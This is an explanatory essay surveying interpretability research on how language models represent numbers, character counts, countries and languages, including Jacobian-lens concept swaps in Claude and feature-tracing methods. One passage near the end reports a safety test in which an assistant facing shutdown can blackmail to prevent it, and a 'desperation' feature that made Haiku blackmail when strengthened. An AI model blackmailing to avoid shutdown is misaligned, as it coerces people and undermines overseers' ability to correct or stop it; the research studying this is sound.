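With a period of 10, the point for 36 is (−0.81, −0.59) and the point for 59 is (0.81, −0.59). The first identity gives −0.65 − 0.35 = −1, and the second gives −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The result is the point (−1, 0), which lies at 180 degrees and stands for a last digit of 5.

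Kantamneni and Tegmark found most of the stages this would require in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into scores for tokens. However, the researchers couldn't isolate the multiplication of cosines and sines, so they know the rotation's inputs and outputs but not how the model performs it.

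To test the helix, they changed the first number in a sum, inserted a vector built from the helix for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real vector and 6.13 for a standard approximation with the same number of dimensions, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between vectors as possible. But the helix did worse than the standard approximation on multiplying a number by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65), on division with the remainder dropped, and on solving a simple equation. The model's vector for 36 therefore probably contains something useful for other operations that the helix leaves out. A researcher who looked only at addition could mistake the part of the vector that suits addition for the model's whole representation of the number.

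### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, give a different account of how models do arithmetic. They studied individual MLP neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that each important neuron follows a simple rule. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another rule might apply whenever the first number is even. Each rule adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics".

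About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for Llama to do the arithmetic. A program matched 91 per cent of these neurons to at least one type of rule. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems to which that rule applied fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other problems. The model still got most answers right, presumably because of the remaining rules.

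The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A neuron that reads from the circle with a period of 10, and is active on only a small part of it, implements a rule such as "the sum ends in 5". Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of waves with the helix's periods. When they replaced the real inputs with these sums, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance.

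Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons together carry out one procedure. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the models' mistakes with the reliability of a true algorithm. They found that the rules together promoted the correct answer slightly less on problems the model got wrong. But a rotation with noisy angles would also produce mistakes, so errors alone can't show which account is right. The missing multiplication step is a better reason to doubt that the models literally rotate anything.

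Nikankin and colleagues also found that roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each of the four basic operations were unique to that operation. This suggests that the models use partly different neurons to add and subtract, though both sets could still read from the same vectors for numbers.

### Where to break a line

Haiku can continue a text with a fixed line width and break the lines in the right places, even though language models receive tokens rather than characters and cannot see the right-hand margin. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in October 2025, explains how.

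In the main example, lines have a limit of 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum.", needs ten more characters, including the space before it, so Haiku starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin.", which needs only five, so Haiku continues on the same line.

The model first has to estimate how many characters are in the line. Attention heads in the first two layers do this from the number of tokens since the last line break, counting about four characters per token and correcting for longer or shorter tokens. Each head covers only part of the range, and the heads' outputs add up to the full estimate.

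To see how Haiku represents the character count, the researchers averaged its vectors separately for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation between these averages. In these dimensions, the averages lie along a twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles. Ten features cover overlapping stretches of the curve. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The curve bends through six dimensions but is one-dimensional, because only the count changes along it. Mathematicians call such a shape a manifold.

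A linear probe predicted the count very well, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). The model represents the count along a curve, which matters for the next step, but the probe result alone is also consistent with a straight line.

Haiku also represents the line width, and it does so on a similar curve at the tokens for line breaks. An attention head then compares the count with the width. A simplified version with a circle in place of the real curve shows how:

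1. Give every character 2 degrees, so that a count of i has the vector (cos 2i°, sin 2i°) and a width of k has the vector (cos 2k°, sin 2k°).
2. The dot product of the two vectors is cos(2(k − i)°). It is largest when i equals k, which is too late to be useful, because the line is already full.
3. Let the head's query and key matrices turn the count's vector by 20 degrees before the comparison. The dot product becomes cos(2(k − i)° − 20°), which is largest when k − i is 10.

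The head now attends most strongly to the previous line break when ten characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 120 characters wide. Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of turn in Haiku's weights. Before the turn, the vectors for count and width were most similar when the two numbers were equal, and even then their cosine similarity was only about 0.25. After the turn, the similarity was close to 1, and a count best matched a slightly larger width.

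This wouldn't work if the count were stored as a single number. The head's matrices could scale or shift the count and the width, but the head would still compare them by multiplying them. The product keeps growing as the line gets longer, so it has no peak near the margin.

One such head isn't enough either, because in the simplified version the dot product is the same with 5 characters remaining as with 15, both being five away from the peak. A second head that turns the count by 40 degrees gives 0.87 for 5 characters and 0.98 for 15, so the two outputs together distinguish these cases. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets. One of them alone would barely distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the sum of their outputs forms a curve on which each number of remaining characters has a different position.

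Finally, the model compares the characters remaining with the length of the next word. It represents them in nearly perpendicular directions, like the two axes of a chart. With 8 characters remaining, "aluminum." is at (8, 10) and "tin." is at (8, 5). A straight line through the points where the two quantities are equal separates the words that fit from the words that don't. On real data, such a boundary, fitted to average vectors, ranked a place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't 91 per cent of the time.

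Interventions support this explanation. When the researchers replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the vector for another count, it changed whether Haiku broke the line. Replacing only the part in the six dimensions was enough. Removing those dimensions hurt Haiku's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break, so the model seems to use them mostly for predicting line breaks.

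The researchers also disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break by inserting the characters "@@" into the text about aluminum. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" can mark a place from which to start counting. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the inserted "@@". Most of the 180 other pairs of characters the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

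### The digit study

In arithmetic, researchers can write down the intermediate values they expect before they look inside a model. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, did this in May 2026 with small transformers that they trained to find a digit of a number in another base. The input gives a number N, a base B and a position D, and the answer is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means taking the remainder after division by B. Take N = 500, B = 16 and D = 1. The formula suggests these steps:

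1. Raise the base to the power of the position: 16¹ = 16.
2. Divide: 500 / 16 = 31.25.
3. Round down to 31.
4. Take the remainder after dividing by 16, which is 15.

Three ten-layer transformers averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that were absent from their training data. Linear probes recovered every value in the formula. At the token for D, which comes after N and B in the input, they recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and both the exact and the rounded quotient with an R² of 0.96. The final answer was easiest to recover late in the network, where the model produces its output. This is the order one would expect if the model followed the formula.

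A linear formula applied directly to N, B and D reached at most 0.50, so simple correlations with the input don't fully explain the probes' results. But the intermediate values were already fairly easy to read before training, in some cases almost as easy as afterwards. The random weights of an untrained transformer mix the inputs in ways a linear probe can use.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the model uses, first by stopping the output positions from attending to the token for D at chosen layers. Accuracy was 99.75 per cent with layers 4 to 9 blocked, 91 per cent with layers 2 to 9 blocked, and 35 per cent when layer 1 was blocked as well. The output therefore depends mostly on information taken from D in very early layers, although the probes read the quotients best at layer 2.

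To find out what information the output positions read from the token for D, the researchers ran a second prompt that differed from the first in only one of its three inputs. At every layer, they replaced that information with its counterpart from the second prompt. Suppose the second prompt has N = 600, which makes its quotient 37.5 and its answer 5. If the output normally uses the quotient at D, the replacement should change the answer from 15 to 5.

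| What differed in the second prompt | Kept the original answer | Gave the second prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions therefore get only the position D from this token. They don't use the quotients that the probes found there, and they don't use Bᴰ either, since that would have changed with B. A search for a smaller set of attention connections that could still do the task gave a similar result. With about a fifth of the connections, the models were still right 93.4 per cent of the time, and N, B and D reached the output by mostly separate routes.

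Darade and Thorat showed that the model doesn't use the copies at D to get the answer. This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. They didn't work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the model may still compute a quotient there. Their finding goes further than the usual objection that a probe might do the computing itself, because researchers could compare the value the probe found with the value the model read from the same place.

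### The same content in another format

The numerals 36 and XXXVI stand for the same number, but adding in columns works only with the first. Format is therefore distinct from content, even when an operation depends on the format. The same is true of Haiku's character count. We can define it as the number of characters since the last line break without mentioning rotation. Representing the count on a curve lets an attention head compare it with the line width easily, but a straight line could have represented the same count.

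A model can also represent values in a format that suits an operation without performing that operation. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months on a circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the model works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway round the circle. The same 28 neurons in one layer do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

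Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving part of an activation from one kind of prompt to another. When they moved it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model generally answered "February". When they moved it from a question whose answer was September into an addition prompt, the model answered 9 or 21, depending on how many months the question had added. A position on the circle of months would be the same for both numbers. Moving the activation from some month questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", also produced the correct sum, 30, so the model had computed the sum but failed to convert it to a month.

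The model therefore represents August in at least two formats, as a point on a circle where the word occurs and as something equivalent to the number 8 where the model adds. We can say the two have the same content because August is the eighth month. But the model converts one vector into another instead of reusing it unchanged, so by the strict standard of reuse they are two states.

The format may not have developed to support the operation. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every set of number embeddings they examined, including older word vectors. The same periods appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger pattern with a period of 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear probe couldn't predict a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings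 better than chance, because numbers with the same last digit were too spread out. A circle in a chart of the embeddings is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to calculate with it.

Gurnee and colleagues' curve may also have a more general cause. When they simulated points in six dimensions that attracted their neighbours and repelled all others, the points formed a similar rippled curve. The representation of any quantity might take this shape if nearby values should be represented similarly and distant values distinctly, whether or not the model needs to rotate the curve.

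We can specify what a state represents without mentioning an operation, but to decide whether it represents that for the model, we usually have to look at an operation that uses it. The tokens for D contained a readable quotient, but the output didn't depend on it, and the quotient's format gave no sign of this. Even on an inferential role theory, no single operation would fix the content of a vector for 36. The helix accounts for addition better than multiplication, and Haiku's count has so far served one task, so a stricter test would be to move a count into a task that uses it differently.

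## Exchanging one country or language for another inside Claude

To test whether different tasks draw on the same state, researchers can make a single change inside a model and then ask it several different questions. Anthropic's researchers did this with countries, languages and other concepts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looked for concepts with the Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap later used to interpret neurons.

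### How the Jacobian lens works

The simplest way to find out what an intermediate activation contains is the logit lens. It skips the remaining layers, applies the model's final rescaling step and the unembedding matrix W directly to the activation h, and ranks the tokens by their scores:

logit lens: softmax(W norm(h))

The lens works well in late layers. In earlier layers, the model may store a concept in a different direction from the one the unembedding reads, and the lens then often returns meaningless word fragments.

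The Jacobian lens adds an estimate of what the skipped layers would have done. Suppose a researcher changes the activation at layer ℓ and position t by a small amount δ. To a first approximation, the final activation at the same position or a later one, t′, changes by

[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] δ

The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final activation changes with one number in the earlier activation. Multiplying the result by W gives the change in every token's score.

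The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt. In a question about capitals, more "France" in an activation may raise the score of "Paris", while in a question about languages it may raise the score of "French". The researchers wanted the direction that makes the model more likely to say "France" itself when the occasion arises. They therefore averaged the Jacobian over a thousand passages of ordinary text, so that effects specific to one context mostly disappear:

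J(ℓ) = average over passages, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Jacobian lens: softmax(W norm(J(ℓ) h))

Each row of the matrix W J(ℓ) is a direction for one token. The researchers call this direction a J-lens vector. The logit lens is the special case where J(ℓ) leaves h unchanged.

Suppose, for example, that activations have two numbers, and the unembedding takes the score for "France" from the second. At some middle layer the activation h is (2, 0), so the logit lens gives "France" a score of 0. If the later layers, on average, add 0.8 to the second number for every unit of the first, then J(ℓ)h is (2, 1.6), and the Jacobian lens gives "France" a score of 1.6, ignoring the rescaling. The J-lens vector for "France" at this layer is (0.8, 1).

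*J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. After the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, and in later layers it shows body parts such as legs and claws. With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26.

Another method, the tuned lens, trains a separate translation for each layer to match the model's final prediction, so it predicts the answer well but is poor at finding the steps before it. On a question that Sonnet answers with "red" after identifying Mars, the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model. However, the Jacobian lens produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

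### One swap and several questions

To exchange France for China, the researchers put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here c contains the amounts of France and China in the activation, and σ exchanges them, as in the earlier example with Texas and California. The pseudoinverse of V, written V⁺, is needed because J-lens vectors overlap. If the vector for France is (1, 0) and the vector for China is (0.6, 0.8), an activation with 3 units of France and 0.5 of China is (3.3, 0.4). Its dot product with the China vector is 2.3, much more than the 0.5 units of China it contains. The pseudoinverse recovers the correct amounts, 3 and 0.5, and the swap exchanges them. Doubling the strength doubles the change, which gives −2 units of France and 5.5 of China.

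The researchers made the same swap at every token position, over a band of middle layers, in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. Sonnet answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds a question about the currency, which Sonnet answered with "Yuan". According to the summary, the swap could have changed only one of these answers if Claude kept separate copies of the country for different types of question.

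Swapping the J-lens vector for France could change Claude's answers about both capitals and languages even if Claude used a different direction for France in each kind of question, because the vector is an average over many contexts. If both directions sometimes led Claude to say "France", the average would contain part of each, and swapping it would change both answers. Researchers could check for separate directions by dividing the vector into parts and testing whether each part changes all the answers or only some of them.

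Even so, this is better evidence of reuse than the Dallas swaps, which were tested only on questions about capitals. The researchers computed the lens from unrelated text and didn't adjust the swap to the question, so the result comes close to meeting the strict requirement that the content remain unchanged.

Swapping works much better for countries than for other concepts. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and twelve swaps for each question. A swap succeeded if the right answer for the new concept became the model's top answer. This happened in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Months were in between, and animal swaps rarely worked. When a swap failed, Sonnet usually kept its original answer.

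Failures were most common when the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly present. For number words, the researchers suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the directions the lens finds, or that the vector it uses for "four" may not line up with the vector for the token "four". Kantamneni and Tegmark found that other models represent numbers as helices, which makes the second explanation plausible because one direction can capture only a small part of a helix.

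### Changing a step that the text doesn't mention

The country appears in the text of the France prompts, but the researchers also swapped concepts that a model has to infer. Sonnet completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6". On 50 questions of this kind, with the new concept chosen at random from the same category, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

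The vector for "spider" might also contain a little of "8", and the swap would then change the answer directly, without the inference. To rule this out, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. If "spider" worked only through a hidden "8", both should take effect at the same depth. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier.

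One of these experiments bears on the shared features that Lindsey and colleagues found when they asked Haiku for opposites. When Sonnet had to give the opposite of 小 (small) in Chinese, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping the English words for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 (big) to 长 (long). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind urges some caution about this result in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Nanda expects English and Chinese words for the same thing to have similar vectors, in which case the English vector may simply approximate the Chinese one.

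### The small part of a concept that changes the answer

Only about 25 J-lens vectors are meaningfully active at a time, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variance in an activation, so the lens does not capture most of what an activation contains. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from so few J-lens vectors.

To find out how much the rest matters, they needed concept vectors that didn't come from the lens. They recorded the activation just before Sonnet answered a request about a concept, such as "Tell me about France", and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, which was its best approximation by 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance.

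Next, the researchers asked Sonnet to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They tried to change its choice by swapping either part, with both scaled to the same size. They ran a similar test on two-step questions, using vectors averaged over prompts that implied the intermediate concept in different ways. Here the J-space part accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

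| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five | New answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row is a control. Changing the remainder might change the answer indirectly, by leading later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. To test this, the researchers held the relevant J-space contents at their original values at every layer and position. Changing the remainder then had almost no effect, so nearly all of its influence went through the J-space.

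The result for naming an item partly follows from the method, since the lens is designed to find directions that affect the model's output. The two-step result is more informative because the intermediate concept never appears in the output. This result also shows how a probe can detect the right concept and still mislead. Most of what distinguishes "China" from other countries in these activations has little effect on the answer, and a probe could be accurate using only that part.

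### The Spanish that Claude names and the Spanish that it writes

The most important experiment for the question of reuse used eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. The researchers gave Sonnet several tasks that depend on the language and swapped its J-lens vector for another language's at the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

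| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after the insertion of a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

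"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks, so its presence doesn't show that the model is using it. Four of the tasks evidently used the same state, which is the kind of reuse we were looking for. But writing Spanish and noticing a French sentence must have relied on something the swap didn't change. *J-Space* interprets this to mean that the model has at least two components or routes for using the same fact.

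The unchanged continuation may have a less interesting explanation. The swap covered only the question, so Sonnet might have read "Spanish" from J-lens vectors at the words of the passage when it continued the text. The continuation would then use the same kind of state in a different place, rather than a separate representation of the language.

A similar experiment with character counts doesn't have this problem, because the researchers made the swap at every position. They showed Sonnet passages with a fixed line width and swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. Sonnet's answer changed from 46 to 65 when they asked for the length of a line, and from F to S when they asked for the first letter of that number. But when Sonnet continued the text, it still broke the line in the right place. The results were similar across eleven passages.

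However, the lens showed no numbers while Sonnet was continuing the text, so the swap had almost nothing to exchange. Sonnet's correct line breaks are better evidence, because it made them without any number the lens could detect. Since Haiku represents the count on a curve when it breaks lines, Sonnet may do the same and convert the count into number words only when a question requires them. By the strict standard of reuse, the count on the curve and the count in number words would be two different states, like August as a point on a circle and August as the number 8.

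The researchers found the same kind of separation when they asked Sonnet to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python. "Python" became much more active in the lens. They also used a probe for Python code after removing its J-space part. It hardly responded to the imagined Python, though it responded strongly to real Python. The instruction seems to have changed what the model could say about the code without changing how it represented the code.

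The part of Claude's activation outside the J-space may hold meanings as well as compute. Whatever keeps a continuation in Spanish lies outside the J-space, but it also carries information about the language that the model uses. On a referential theory, this state and the one in the J-space could both represent Spanish in different formats. An inferential role theorist would say they have different roles, because only the J-space state leads to conclusions about authors and currencies. People show a similar split when they follow a grammar rule in their own language that they couldn't state.

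### What Claude can do without the J-space

In another experiment, the researchers removed the J-space's main contents instead of exchanging them. At each position in a band of layers, they deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for tokens the model was likely to output next. With the widest band, Sonnet's accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero.

Sonnet could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a review was positive, recognize ungrammatical sentences and find answers in a passage almost as well as before. But its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematical word problems fell less when it wrote out its reasoning, presumably because it could read the intermediate results from its own text.

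The researchers describe this as a difference between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. That fits the two-step questions, but performance also fell sharply on translation and trivia questions, and many trivia questions only require recalling a fact. The difference may partly be between producing an answer and choosing one already in the prompt. The researchers say they can't predict whether a task will need the J-space.

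### Whether "France" means more than "say France"

The J-lens vector for "France" is defined as a direction that makes Claude more likely to say "France". It could therefore represent an instruction to say the word, like the features labelled "say Austin" in Haiku, rather than the country.

One experiment tests whether the "France" vector only means "say France". Sonnet read a sentence that implied a country without naming it, by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The researchers then asked it to name either that country or a different one. When they removed the "France" vector from the early layers of the J-space's range, Sonnet could still name France when asked to. But when asked for a different country, it became about five times as likely to say France. If the vector only meant "say France", removing it should have made Sonnet less likely to say France.

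Removing the vector from later layers did make "France" less likely in both tasks. So in the middle of the network, the vector for a token seems to stand for something closer to the concept, while near the end of the network it seems to stand for an intention to say the word. A planned rhyme also affected the word before it. Sonnet continued "The soldier marched into the night," with a line ending in "the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. Swapping "fight" for "light" at every position changed the ending to "the morning light", with "morning" in place of "coming".

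The way the researchers chose these directions may also explain why they have such wide effects. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplifies a J-lens vector about ten times as strongly as a random direction. The researchers take this as a sign that the J-space broadcasts information to the rest of the network. In another invited commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that we should expect the lens to pick out directions with large effects, even if each works differently. They accept that Claude has a special set of concepts available for reasoning and report, but they aren't yet convinced that these concepts form a unified system. Reuse doesn't require a unified system, since many computations could use "France" even if it had little to do with how Claude uses "nine".

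### Concepts without a word of their own

The lens has one vector per token, so it can't fully show a concept whose name takes several tokens. For example, it shows "blackmail" only as "black". To partly fix this, the researchers built vectors for about 12,700 common words from the model's average activation just before each word would naturally occur. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" with these vectors changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, these vectors sometimes show the answer before the steps that lead to it.

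A word in the lens also doesn't have to correspond to a separate concept. After Sonnet read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the 25 or so active vectors may describe several aspects of one thing. Their theory of the brain inspired the study, and they see the J-space as a step towards machine consciousness, on which Anthropic's researchers take no position.

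Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether a concept enters the J-space all at once or by degrees. In response, the researchers mixed the input embeddings of two countries and placed the mixture after phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it was usually close to one country or the other. This measurement didn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that later layers receive fairly definite content.

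Finally, the lens returns a list of concepts without showing how they are related. If it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell from the list that the eight legs belong to the spider. The lens would miss structure like the roles that McCoy and colleagues found in GPT-OSS.

### Results from an open model

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a lens computed from only 25 passages. Nanda accepts the study's main claim, that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory that the lens can partly read. In Qwen, swaps changed the intermediate concept in multilingual prompts, as they had in Claude, and had a weak effect on which item the model named. The experiments with rhymes and arithmetic failed. Nanda says the team may have made mistakes, or Qwen may be a weaker model.

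Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese phrases, so its lens can show some things that an English vocabulary can't express. On ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed phrases such as "what does this mean". When the team pushed the activations away from these phrases, Qwen missed puns and wordplay more often. If this preliminary result holds up, the lens can detect an operation the model is carrying out as well as the concepts it is working on, much as a function vector can represent the operation of finding an opposite.

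The two-step questions gave a less favourable result, because in Qwen swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda thinks the questions may have been too easy, and that a model could answer them without identifying the intermediate concept. For example, when asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general "Frenchness" with a direction for capitals and reach "Paris" without first identifying France. Swapping "France" would still change the answer, because it would change the Frenchness. Nanda considers this unlikely in Claude, where swapping the intermediate concept in the middle layers worked better than swapping the answer there.

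If this explanation were also right for Claude, Claude would still use the same content to answer the questions about the capital, the language and the currency. But that content would be a loose association with France rather than a representation of the country itself, and the step from champagne to Paris would hardly count as an inference.

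## Two components that respond to green and do different things

The Jacobian lens describes an activation by the words it makes more likely, but two activations can promote the same word and still have different effects later in the network. Goel, Kauvar and Turner give an example in the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They asked a model "What is the color of grass?" and found two transcoder features, Feature A and Feature B, that were active at the same token and in similar middle layers. Both promoted words for "green" and were most active on computer code that mentions the colour. Inhibiting Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting Feature A had no effect.

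Researchers usually describe a feature by the texts that activate it most strongly (an input-side description) or by the tokens whose scores it raises directly (an output-side description). Output-side descriptions can reveal what input-side ones miss, as with the neuron that adds "John", but here neither kind distinguishes the two features. A feature in the middle of the network acts mostly through later features, so Goel and colleagues also looked at which later features each of the two feeds.

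### Ranking the downstream connections

The weights give every pair of features a fixed connection strength. Sorting by strength alone would be misleading, because two strongly connected features may never be active in the same text. The researchers therefore weight each connection by how much the two features are active together in ordinary text, using a measure called TWERA.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A green feature has a connection of 0.5 to a traffic-light feature and 0.3 to a colour-code feature. When the green feature is active, the traffic-light feature is active 1 per cent of the time and the colour-code feature 40 per cent of the time. Multiplying each connection by the corresponding percentage gives weighted connections of 0.005 and 0.12, so the colour-code feature ranks first.

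Feature A mainly feeds features for writing hex codes, the six-character codes that programmers use to specify colours. Feature B feeds features for naming colours in several languages, including one that promotes "green" as the next word. The researchers therefore expected Feature A to matter when they asked the model for the hex value of green. The model normally answered 00FF00, but with Feature A inhibited it answered 0000FF, which is blue. A more complete test would also inhibit Feature B on this question to see whether writing the code depends on it.

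To test the method more widely, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when they inhibited it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one, and scored the position of the right feature as

(rank − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A score of 0 is perfect, and random guessing would average 0.5.

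| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The best score corresponds to an average position of about 2.4 in a group of five, where guessing would average 3, so the improvement is modest. The researchers also chose groups whose members had similar standard descriptions, which partly explains why those descriptions did so badly.

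The method also helped with a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could use blackmail to prevent it. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to blackmail. The researchers compared several features related to desperation and found that only one made the model blackmail when strengthened. That feature fed into features for acting on desperation, while the others fed into features for talking about it.

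### Whether a feature's meaning is its later role

Opus had to predict which feature would change an answer. Causal information should help with that task whatever meaning turns out to be, so these results are not strong evidence that a feature's meaning is its role in later computation. On an inferential role theory, Features A and B would differ in meaning because they lead to different conclusions, and "green" would be an incomplete label for both.

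The downstream descriptions also depend on other labels. "Feature A feeds hex-code features" is informative only if someone has already identified those later features, usually from their activating texts and promoted tokens. If we defined every feature by the ones after it, the definitions would end at the output, where a feature only raises the scores of words. Block's version of an inferential role avoids this by including the inferences that lead to a sentence as well as those that lead from it. The activating texts provide something like the inferences that lead to a sentence, and Opus did best when it had both those texts and the downstream descriptions.

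On a referential theory, both features could represent the colour green in different formats, just as August can be represented as a point on a circle or as the number 8. Whether or not they do, the model may have no single state for green that it uses both to name the colour and to write its code.

Both green features promote the word "green", so the Jacobian lens's vector for that word might contain part of each, even if the model kept two separate states. This adds to the doubt about replacing France with China in Claude.

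Feature A also shows that a feature's role need not affect every answer. Its connections to the hex-code features are in the weights whatever the prompt, but they made no difference to the answer about grass. A feature's role is therefore what it can contribute in a suitable context.

### Learned features and the model's own neurons

Researchers trained a separate network to find Features A and B, so we can also ask whether they are really parts of the model. The same question applies to sparse autoencoders, which have been the most common tool for finding features. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a longer list of feature strengths f, then rebuilds the activation from them:

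f = g(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

The function g is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b and c so that x̂ is close to x while few entries of f are active. In the earlier example with Texas, French and cooking, x has two numbers and f would have three. Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, so they have to label the features afterwards.

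Researchers also have to choose how many features the autoencoder has, and this choice can distort the result. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a model that represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A larger autoencoder might instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle". These nine features would hide how the model combines colours with shapes. Arora and colleagues add that learned features leave part of the activation unexplained, and that a specific feature can take over some of the cases a general one should cover.

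For these reasons, Arora and colleagues prefer to trace circuits through the model's own neurons. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". When the researchers set all but about 200 neurons to their average activations, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. Circuits built from the output of the whole MLP layer, where the contributions of different neurons are already mixed, were about a hundred times larger.

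*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a stronger claim about neurons. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them the neuron's poles. It estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. The exact figures depend on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single job.

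Cammarata thinks that when a neuron's function gradually expands, researchers often mistake it for a mixture of unrelated functions. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the texts that activate it have nothing in common.

Cammarata also rejects a famous example of superposition that he and Chris Olah found in an image model in 2019. A feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, and they assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination. This argument, like the one about the green features, depends on what happens downstream.

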